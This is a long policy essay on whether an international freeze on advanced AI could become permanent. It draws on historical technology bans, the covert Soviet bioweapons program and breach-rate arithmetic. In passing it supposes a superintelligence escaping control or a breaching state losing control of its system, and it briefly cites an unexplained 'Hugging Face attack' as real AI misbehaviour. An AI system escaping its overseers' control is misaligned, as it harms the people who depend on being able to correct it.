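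AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries resisting nuclear power have forgone benefits of $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. Most of the people nuclear power would have saved never learn this, so they can't campaign for it. France's reactors also put little pressure on Germany, because Germans could buy French electricity. People in a country that froze AI might likewise buy foreign AI services.

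European limits on genetically modified crops have lasted since the late 1990s for some of the same reasons. They have held even though farmers in North and South America adopted the crops widely and the United States, Canada and Argentina won a trade case against the EU in 2006. European farmers still grow very little of them, but import large amounts of modified soy to feed their animals. The EU has recently been loosening its rules for gene-edited plants, so the limits may be weakening.

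People once made the same prediction about human cloning that they now make about AI. Karpf recounts in *The myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 the magazine *Wired* repeatedly predicted human cloning, arguing that a rogue laboratory or China would do it if the American government did not fund it. Nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Sandberg's explanation is that very few people want to.

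In 2018 a scientist in China broke the related norm against germline editing, which means changing an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants can inherit. He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and another couple had a third edited baby in 2019. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. Grace notes that countries avoid this technology without an explicit agreement, even though it might make them more competitive. Supporters of restraint can take encouragement from the fact that China, the expected holdout, punished him, but it gave up little by doing so, since three edited children would not have made the country any stronger.

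Much more money was at stake in geoengineering. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) examines a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It would cost roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year, while a large country could expect benefits of at least tens of billions. The benefits to the whole world could reach $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. A country could do this without an international agreement, but no large country has. Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups prevented most of the research, so nobody knows whether the risks are small. If they are large, the benefits are overstated and the temptation was weaker than it appears.

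### A ban broken in secret

Biological weapons are the worst case for treaties. In 1969, President Nixon ended the American program to develop them. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The Soviet Union signed the convention while starting a much larger program of its own.

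*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas 2016) reconstructs the Soviet decision mainly from interviews with scientists who worked in the program, since the archives remain closed. The Soviet Union had developed biological weapons since 1928 and had a civilian industry that could hide new laboratories. Soviet biologists were far behind the West in genetic engineering. They weren't especially interested in weapons but knew that appealing to the military was the best way to get money. The generals liked any technology that the Americans might have. They thought engineered diseases could help in a war with the United States or China, and they had good reason to expect that nobody would find out.

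By the earlier formula for cheating, the expected gain was large and the chance of detection was close to zero, because the convention had no inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a review of arms and export agreements, therefore treats verification as essential for an AI agreement.

Soviet officials also heard that the Americans were cheating. A Soviet delegation visited a former American weapons site in 1972 and complained that the tour was superficial. The KGB regularly briefed the Soviet program's scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons. The American government had made this easier to believe by feeding Moscow false hints of a secret program in the late 1960s. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that two historians called this deception "a horrendous mistake". The United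 States had in fact stopped, but it had no convincing way to show that to a suspicious rival.

The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons program secret for about twenty years. When anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979, the authorities blamed contaminated meat. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident thirteen years later. Britain and the United States still suspected that the weapons work was continuing and challenged Russia about it in 1993, according to *Nuclear blindness*.

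Some of the scientists Moscow sent to Asilomar hid their ties to this program. Nobody has shown that Soviet laboratories broke the 1974 moratorium during its seven months, but "universally observed" is a strong claim to make about research in a country that kept its laboratories secret.

The violation did not lead the United States to resume its own program. American intelligence about it was poor, so for years there was no proven violation to respond to. The weapons were also not very useful, which was partly why the United States had dropped them, and the Soviet Union never completed the missile system meant to carry them to America. A secret AI project might be more useful. If it produced a much more capable system, its owner could use that system long before anyone proved it existed.

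### Why some bans hold

Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide and enforce. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, when the rewards are strong, or when many parties have a say. He adds that "none of the bans have been watertight."

#### The size of the gain

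A ban can last even when a holdout gains a lot from ignoring it, but it matters a great deal whether the gain comes at the expense of those who abstain. French reactors did not harm Germany and American soy fed European cattle, whereas foreign encryption companies took customers away from American ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty held for most countries, but after India tested a nuclear device in 1974, neighboring Pakistan sped up its own program and eventually tested too.

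AI does badly on this measure. If Matthew Barnett is right that a defector could outgrow the rest of the world combined, the defector's gain would be more than ten times the highest estimate for geoengineering. Geoengineering's benefits would also be spread across the planet. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* concedes that uncertainty about who could capture the benefits is the biggest weakness of its case studies, and expects companies to capture AI's benefits more easily. Maas also points out that governments have found it easier to abandon projects that would earn nothing for years, whereas AI companies can sell every intermediate model.

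*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger's reply to Barnett for AI Impacts, argues that politicians do not know that AI will deliver such riches, only that somebody is telling them it will, as the promoters of other technologies always have. This is a good point about distant promises of superintelligence, but it has less force now that Washington and Beijing both treat AI as a strategic priority.

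#### Visibility and the cost of entry

A nuclear plant is easy to recognize even during construction, while a biological weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory. AI is somewhere between the two, since it is easier to find a large data center than to tell what it is used for. For the next few years, AI will probably be closer to nuclear technology in how easily it can be detected, but better algorithms will make it more like biology.

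Nuclear weapons are also expensive for each new country that wants them, and North Korea's bomb did not give any other country one. If a holdout trained a more capable AI model and published the weights, thousands of organizations could have it the next day. Heninger argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation, and a freeze on new models targets innovation. But the freeze has to work before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett, the MIRI researcher, warns that once such a model existed, authorities would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it.

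Another reason Heninger expects holdouts to be weak is that most innovation in an industry happens in a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, the work usually does not reappear elsewhere. Countries that now build nuclear plants still use designs from before 1970. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did, but those vaccines were less effective. This argument applies to AI in most of the world but not in China, which already has its own developers and chipmakers and would not need the American cluster to move there.

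#### Moral stigma

Stigma can deter people whom the law would not reach. AI Impacts says an oil executive who paid to dim the sun would look like a Bond villain. The regulators who enforce such norms also lean toward caution, because they take the blame for approving something harmful and get little credit for approving something good. Grace's starkest example is the American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

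Researchers are most open to a taboo while a field is young. The taboo on geoengineering research weakened in 2006, when the editor of a leading climate journal broke it, and the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. AI is no longer a young field, and many people have built careers on it or depend on it as users. Superintelligence could still acquire a stigma of its own, as human cloning did while the rest of biology flourished. An accident would probably help create that stigma, since opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima and Chernobyl. Stigma is local, however, and France kept building nuclear reactors after Italians voted against them in Italy.

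#### How much failure a ban can tolerate

Nearly all lasting technology bans have had some holdouts or violators, but people still consider them successes. Nine nuclear powers are much better than thirty, and the births of three gene-edited children have had little wider effect. For supporters of an AI freeze who fear that a single superintelligence could escape control, however, the freeze would fail if even one holdout built one. A freeze only as effective as the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not satisfy them.

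For someone who fears stagnation, the fact that some countries stay out of a ban is less reassuring than it sounds, because the ban can still last in the countries that adopt it. Germany's ban on reactors worked in Germany without stopping France. None of the lasting bans needed a world government or a police state, which is Heninger's main argument against Barnett. Heninger suggests that someone told in 1978 that the United States would not start and finish any new nuclear plants for the next 45 years might have guessed at a war or a dictatorship. The actual cause was a regulator that kept adding requirements.

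### Missing cases and short histories

Maas thinks that we underestimate how often restraint works, because people remember the weapons that arms control failed to stop more readily than the ones nobody built. Few people know of Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, because it was never built. Even historians who know of such a project may assume that it was never feasible, reasoning that its sponsors would otherwise have raced to finish it. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of restraint, many of which need further analysis.

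Other biases lead to overcounting restraint. Researchers who look for restraint will include cases that weren't restraint, such as technologies that weren't worth building. Maas suggests that electric cars lost out in the early 1900s partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also heavy and gave a short range. Teller's bomb may have had no military purpose that several smaller ones couldn't serve. Successful cheating also leaves as few traces as successful restraint, so anyone who had compiled a table like the one above in 1985 would probably have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a ban that the great powers obeyed.

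The record is also short. Heninger acknowledges that most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, and he thinks it is useful for judging a pause of 100 years but not one of 1,000. The Partial Test Ban Treaty is 63 years old. An 1868 ban on exploding bullets is among the oldest well-documented examples, and accounts of older bans tend to prove unreliable when checked. Keeping a ban in place for longer would require persuading people who were not yet born when it began, and Heninger doubts that a police state would be any better at this than an ordinary regulator. Countries have often kept up a costly ban for twenty or thirty years while others went ahead, but none has done so for long enough to show whether such a ban could be permanent.

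## Whether the leaks answer the fear of a permanent freeze

People who think an AI freeze could not be permanent rarely set out their argument in full. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Some capable actor will always be outside the freeze, or will cheat on it.
2. Sooner or later, such an actor will want to build more advanced AI.
3. It will be able to, because the cost keeps falling.
4. Once it succeeds, the freeze will end or stop mattering.
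5. Permanent stagnation is therefore unlikely.

All four premises are plausible for a unilateral freeze but more doubtful for a global one, which is the kind that people worried about stagnation have most reason to fear.

### An outsider with the means and the motive

Premise 1 holds for any freeze that China has not joined. If China did join, no outsider could soon build a frontier system without chips from the United States and its allies, so the premise would hold only if someone cheated. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told a US Senate hearing in April 2023 that a verifiable international pause would be "close to impossible" to negotiate, according to Fox News. That seems too pessimistic about the next few years, since a secret project on the scale of today's largest training runs would need a site that satellites can detect. Cheating should get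 easier as methods improve, so premise 1 is weakest at the start of a global freeze and grows stronger with time, unless the members also manage to stop the research.

The forum essay *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* overstates the motive to race. It calls pausing a dominated strategy, meaning one that leaves an actor worse off whatever the others do, and concludes that no rational actor who wants to survive could choose it, however dangerous they thought superintelligence. But with Carlsmith's odds, a country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. Racing dominates only for governments that think the risk is fairly low. Still, premise 2 requires only one such government at some point, and a freeze of two centuries would have to survive 50 American presidential terms and every change of leadership in every other capable state.

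### The technology completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives the best-known general reason to expect that someone will eventually succeed. Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture is that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

Bostrom argues that a government can delay a capability by spending its research money elsewhere, but not prevent it indefinitely. He thinks general progress in instruments and theories eventually opens an indirect route, or makes the direct one so easy that a tiny effort is enough. AI gained from this kind of progress, because Nvidia developed its graphics chips for video games years before AI researchers found them useful.

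The conjecture covers only possible technologies, but human-level AI is very probably one of them. Matthew Barnett points out that the human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 12 watts, so physics evidently allows that much intelligence in a small, low-power device.

Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false. It would fail if some capability stayed out of reach after an indefinitely long effort, or if people could develop a capability but never did, even though research in general continued. A permanent AI freeze while other research continued would be a counterexample of the second kind, so citing the conjecture to rule out such a freeze comes close to assuming the answer.

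The condition that development not cease is more useful, because it suggests how much a permanent freeze would have to stop. Under a loose freeze, chipmaking, statistics and neuroscience would continue, and a discovery in any of them could make the forbidden system easier to build. The MIRI draft would ban research that improves AI chips or makes training much cheaper. The longer such a ban lasted, the further it would have to reach into other sciences, until it covered a good part of computer science, and few governments would want to maintain a ban that broad for centuries.

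The conjecture is less reassuring than it first appears, partly because Bostrom attaches no dates to it, so it is consistent with a delay of a thousand years. He also defines technology broadly enough to include techniques and institutions. Continued progress would therefore bring better ways to locate chips, watch researchers and maintain a treaty, as well as easier ways to build AI. The conjecture doesn't specify which would come first.

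### What a breach would bring

A breach of the freeze wouldn't guarantee the benefits of AI, though people who count on one usually imagine that it would. Bostrom cautions, alongside his conjecture, that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it in a particular way, or at all. A government that built superintelligence in secret might use it to dominate its rivals and share nothing, or it might lose control of the system and have no benefits to share. Either outcome would end the stagnation without providing the cures and longer lives that some people wanted.

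Abilities that already exist, including harmful ones, would leak first. The Washington Free Beacon reports that Chinese hackers have attacked Taiwanese government websites with the kind of program that people can build on an open-weight model, and it concludes that a pause would come too late. A pause would come too late to prevent attacks of that kind, but the medicine that accelerationists hope for probably needs systems that nobody has released, and those would leak much later.

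A very late breach could be the worst kind. Bostrom mentions an extreme case in which a pause holds until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, after which nobody can govern it.

### The arithmetic of survival

How unlikely permanent stagnation is depends on how often breaches happen. Call a breach decisive if someone builds a system capable enough to end the freeze or make it irrelevant, and let h be the chance of a decisive breach in any one year. If h stays constant, a freeze lasts T years with probability

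(1 − h)^T.

For example, if ten states each had an independent 0.5% chance per year of breaking the freeze, h would be about 5%. The freeze would then have a 60% chance of lasting ten years and a 0.6% chance of lasting a century. If tighter enforcement reduced h to 0.1%, the chance of lasting a century would be 90%.

Nobody knows in advance which of these a real freeze would resemble. If the two are equally likely, the chance of a freeze lasting a century is the average of 0.6% and 90%, or about 46%. Averaging the breach rates instead gives 2.55% a year and a chance of less than 8%. That is far too low, because nearly all the tight freezes would still be in place after a century, even though nearly all the leaky ones would have ended.

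| Yearly chance of a decisive breach | Lasts 10 years | 30 years | 100 years | 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% | Almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% |
| Equally likely to be 5% or 0.1% | 79% | 59% | 46% | 18% |
| 90% likely to be 5%, 10% likely to be 0.1% | 64% | 29% | 10% | 4% |

Nearly all the long-run risk therefore comes from the possibility of a tight regime. In the bottom row, the chance that the freeze lasts a century is almost the same as the chance that it was tight from the start. More evidence that ordinary freezes leak would hardly change that figure, unless it also showed that a tight freeze was harder to create.

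People living under a freeze would also find the prospect of leaks less reassuring with each year that passed without one. Someone who began with even odds that the regime was tight would be 73% confident of it after 20 years without a breach, and 93% confident after 50.

In reality, better algorithms and cheaper chips should raise the breach rate, h, over time. This is the strongest argument that leaks would keep a freeze from being permanent. If h began at 1% a year and doubled every five years, a freeze would have about an 80% chance of lasting ten years, a one-in-three chance of lasting twenty, and about a 1% chance of lasting thirty. For a freeze to last much longer, something would have to hold h down while training got cheaper.

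Even a leaky freeze could outlast many of the people now alive. A freeze with a constant 5% chance of breaking each year lasts 20 years on average. The average person in Bostrom's calculation has 40 years left, which corresponds to a 2.5% chance of dying each year. Death accounts for a third of the combined 7.5% yearly chance that either the person dies or the freeze breaks, so about a third of the people alive at the start would die before the freeze broke. If the yearly chance of a break were 0.1%, 96% of them would.

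### What could close the leaks

A dominant state or a world authority would remove most of the competition that leads states to breach a freeze. No such authority exists, and the great powers would resist one. The most likely way for one to emerge may be through AI itself, if the first country to build a decisive system used it to forbid everyone else from building another. Everyone else would then be under a permanent freeze, but the ruling country would presumably keep its own system, so advanced AI would still exist under that country's monopoly.

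Governments could also use AI to enforce a freeze. Barnett quotes Bostrom's scenario in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and large numbers of officers work around the clock to review whatever software flags as suspicious. The cost of those officers used to be a good reason to doubt that any state could watch everybody. But a freeze on building new AI systems would leave existing ones in use, and they could already do much of the officers' work.

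In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue fixed goals for millions of years. Human institutions drift because their members die and their successors want other things. An institution run by AGI could store its goals digitally, correct copying errors, and use a backup to restore a system that is damaged or has drifted from those goals. They also argue that such an institution could probably last if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

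That would overcome the main obstacle to a very long ban, the need to persuade people who are not yet born. But Finnveden and colleagues assume AGI, which a freeze would normally forbid. Anyone who wanted to lock in a freeze this way would have to build AGI first or exempt the enforcers from the ban. Today's models might be good enough to run a surveillance system but not reliable enough to run a government for centuries. A freeze that is permanent in the strict sense therefore probably needs more capable AI than a strict freeze would allow.

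Shared stigma would take fewer resources than surveillance, and it can outlast the government that created it. Barnett's example is Germany, where people in the formerly communist east still vote for socialist politicians more often than people in the west do. He worries that a political culture formed by decades of enforcement could likewise survive the end of a pause. But stigma would close the leaks only if every capable state shared it, and attitudes to AI differ widely between countries.

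If the world lost its chip industry, a country that wanted to break the freeze would need a decade or more to rebuild it, by Scher and colleagues' estimate, and other countries would have plenty of time to notice. During a long freeze, engineers would also retire, and a good deal of unwritten knowledge would be lost. But because phones, cars and games consoles need advanced chips too, Nora Belrose, the opponent of a pause whom Scott Alexander quotes, argues that hardware is politically much harder to stop than AI training. A war over Taiwan could damage the chip industry more than any treaty would.

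#### Endless postponement

Officials might keep putting off the launch of superintelligence. Bostrom traces this danger to hyperbolic discounting, the tendency to discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. He gives the example of a reluctant swimmer, and calculates that ordinary discounting could explain the swimmer's reluctance only at a rate of about 50% a minute.

The same habit could postpone a launch. Suppose officials put the immediate downside of launching superintelligence, mainly the fear of disaster, at 10 and the later benefits at 15, and they give everything after this year half weight. Launching now is worth 7.5 − 10, or −2.5. Launching next year is worth half of (15 − 10), or +2.5. So they choose to wait, and next year they face the same numbers again.

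Bostrom adds that officials might postpone forever without being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each group can afford to wait decades, and by then another such group has replaced it. His simplest model gives this idea little support, however. In that model the best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe falls to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. People with 40 years left would wait about nine years, and people with 60 years left about thirteen. Replacing the second group with another just like it would not move the date, because the risk would have kept falling in the meantime.

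The delay can become endless if safety research stalls, and Belrose expects a pause to stall it because researchers could test their ideas only on old models. Bostrom calculates the best delay when the risk starts at 50% and people discount the future by 3% a year. It is 11 years if the risk falls by 10% a year, 29 years if it falls by 1%, and 142 years if it falls by 0.1%. If the risk never falls, it is best never to launch. But if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now, it is best to launch at once, except when the risk falls by 10% a year.

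None of these routes looks likely for a freeze that today's governments might adopt, although several could reinforce one another. For example, AI would make enforcement easier for a world authority. The chance of a tight regime is probably below one in ten, so the bottom row of the table is the most realistic. But even a 10% chance of a century without more advanced AI is large enough to influence treaty design.

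### Would a freeze be permanent, or would China race ahead?

Opponents of a freeze often warn both that it would be permanent and that China would race ahead. These warnings conflict if the first means that AI progress would stop worldwide, because China would still be building more advanced AI. But both could be right about the United States, which could keep its own ban for decades while China took the lead.

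Belrose avoids the conflict by treating the two warnings as alternatives. In *AI pause will likely backfire* and the discussion below it, Belrose argues that a global pause is unlikely, and that enforcing one would create an unacceptable risk of permanent global tyranny. Belrose considers either argument enough reason to oppose a pause, so the two can apply to different outcomes. When a reader complained that this structure was hard to see, Belrose agreed that the essay could have been clearer.

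This kind of argument is valid, but opponents of a freeze who use it cannot count both harms in full. If q is the chance that a freeze becomes global and tight, the harm of worldwide stagnation gets a weight of q, and the harm of losing to China gets at most 1 − q. Opponents who are certain that China would defect have to set q at zero and drop the argument about stagnation. If they instead think a world police state is likely, they have to accept that it would probably enforce the freeze in China too.

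At the 2023 hearing, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces, made only the claim about China. He said China required generative models to show "socialist characteristics" and feared that such models would become the world's standard if the United States gave up its "nascent advantage". The leaks do not weaken this argument, which assumes that development will continue abroad. The argument applies mainly to closed models, because users can retrain an open-weight model to remove at least some of its political limits.

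If the American ban lasted and China moved ahead, Americans would be more likely to lose power than to lose medicine, because they could probably buy the medicine from China. Someone who fears both losses is therefore mostly worried about depending on a rival, and should present the argument that way.

One scenario does connect the two warnings for the whole world. China, or any other country, could break a freeze, build AGI first, and then use it as Finnveden and colleagues describe, to make its own rule permanent. The breach would end the freeze, but it might also end the competition that later breaches depend on. So the leaks make permanent stagnation less likely, but they don't protect against other permanent outcomes.

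### What each side can use

The leaks answer most of the accelerationist argument that any freeze would end progress forever. That argument still has force against a tightly enforced global freeze with no expiry date, but very little against a freeze by one country or a short agreement between rivals. Accelerationists can still argue that a freeze would pass power to rivals and that delay does harm. Bostrom notes that some 170,000 people die every day of disease, aging and other causes. Over a 20-year freeze, that comes to more than 1.2 billion deaths, though nobody knows how many of them advanced AI would have prevented.

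The weight a 20-year delay deserves depends on whose interests count. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, attacks Bostrom for leaving out future generations and says the thought of policymakers using the paper gives him nightmares. Bostrom wrote in a forum reply to similar criticism that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people, but he thought the implications of doing so were worth working out. In 2003 he had counted future people and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, arguing that a delay of more than ten million years could be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

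The leaks are therefore most reassuring to people who think about the very long term, because they consider a delay of a few decades trivial and fear only a closed regime. Many accelerationists, however, appeal to the interests of people now alive, to whom the leaks are least reassuring.

Häggström also wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence. This demand is harder to reconcile with the leaks, because when a holdout breaks a freeze, one government or company decides for everybody. Accelerationists who take comfort in the leaks are counting on this, and they ought to explain why it would be acceptable.

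Advocates of a freeze can use the leaks to answer the charge that they want to stop progress forever. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually. They suggest that genetically engineered geniuses could manage the transition safely. So it would be unfair to say that they want permanent stagnation.

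But the geniuses in this plan would first have to be born and grow up. If that takes 30 years, a freeze with a 5% yearly chance of a breach has only a 21% chance of lasting long enough. With a 0.1% yearly chance, the freeze would almost certainly last long enough, but it would probably still be in place a century later. Advocates who need 30 years therefore cannot also rely on leaks to keep the freeze temporary. They are making the same mistake as opponents who count the full harm of both stagnation and Chinese victory.

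A shorter freeze is easier to defend. With a 2% chance of a breach each year, a freeze would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years and a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. Advocates of a shorter freeze would have to explain what safety researchers could achieve in ten years. Belrose expects they would achieve little, citing mainly their record before GPT-3 appeared in 2020. Researchers then had no general AI system to study and, in Belrose's view, produced mostly theories that turned out to be useless or misleading. This objection was stronger in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with GPT-4. Today's models are far more capable, and incidents such as the Hugging Face attack give researchers real misbehavior to investigate.

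If a breach ended the freeze, even good safety research would help only if the developer responsible used it. A state that had refused to join, or had cheated, would be the least likely to welcome safety advice from the members. Advocates who expect their freeze to leak therefore have good reason to publish safety methods that even a hostile laboratory could apply cheaply.
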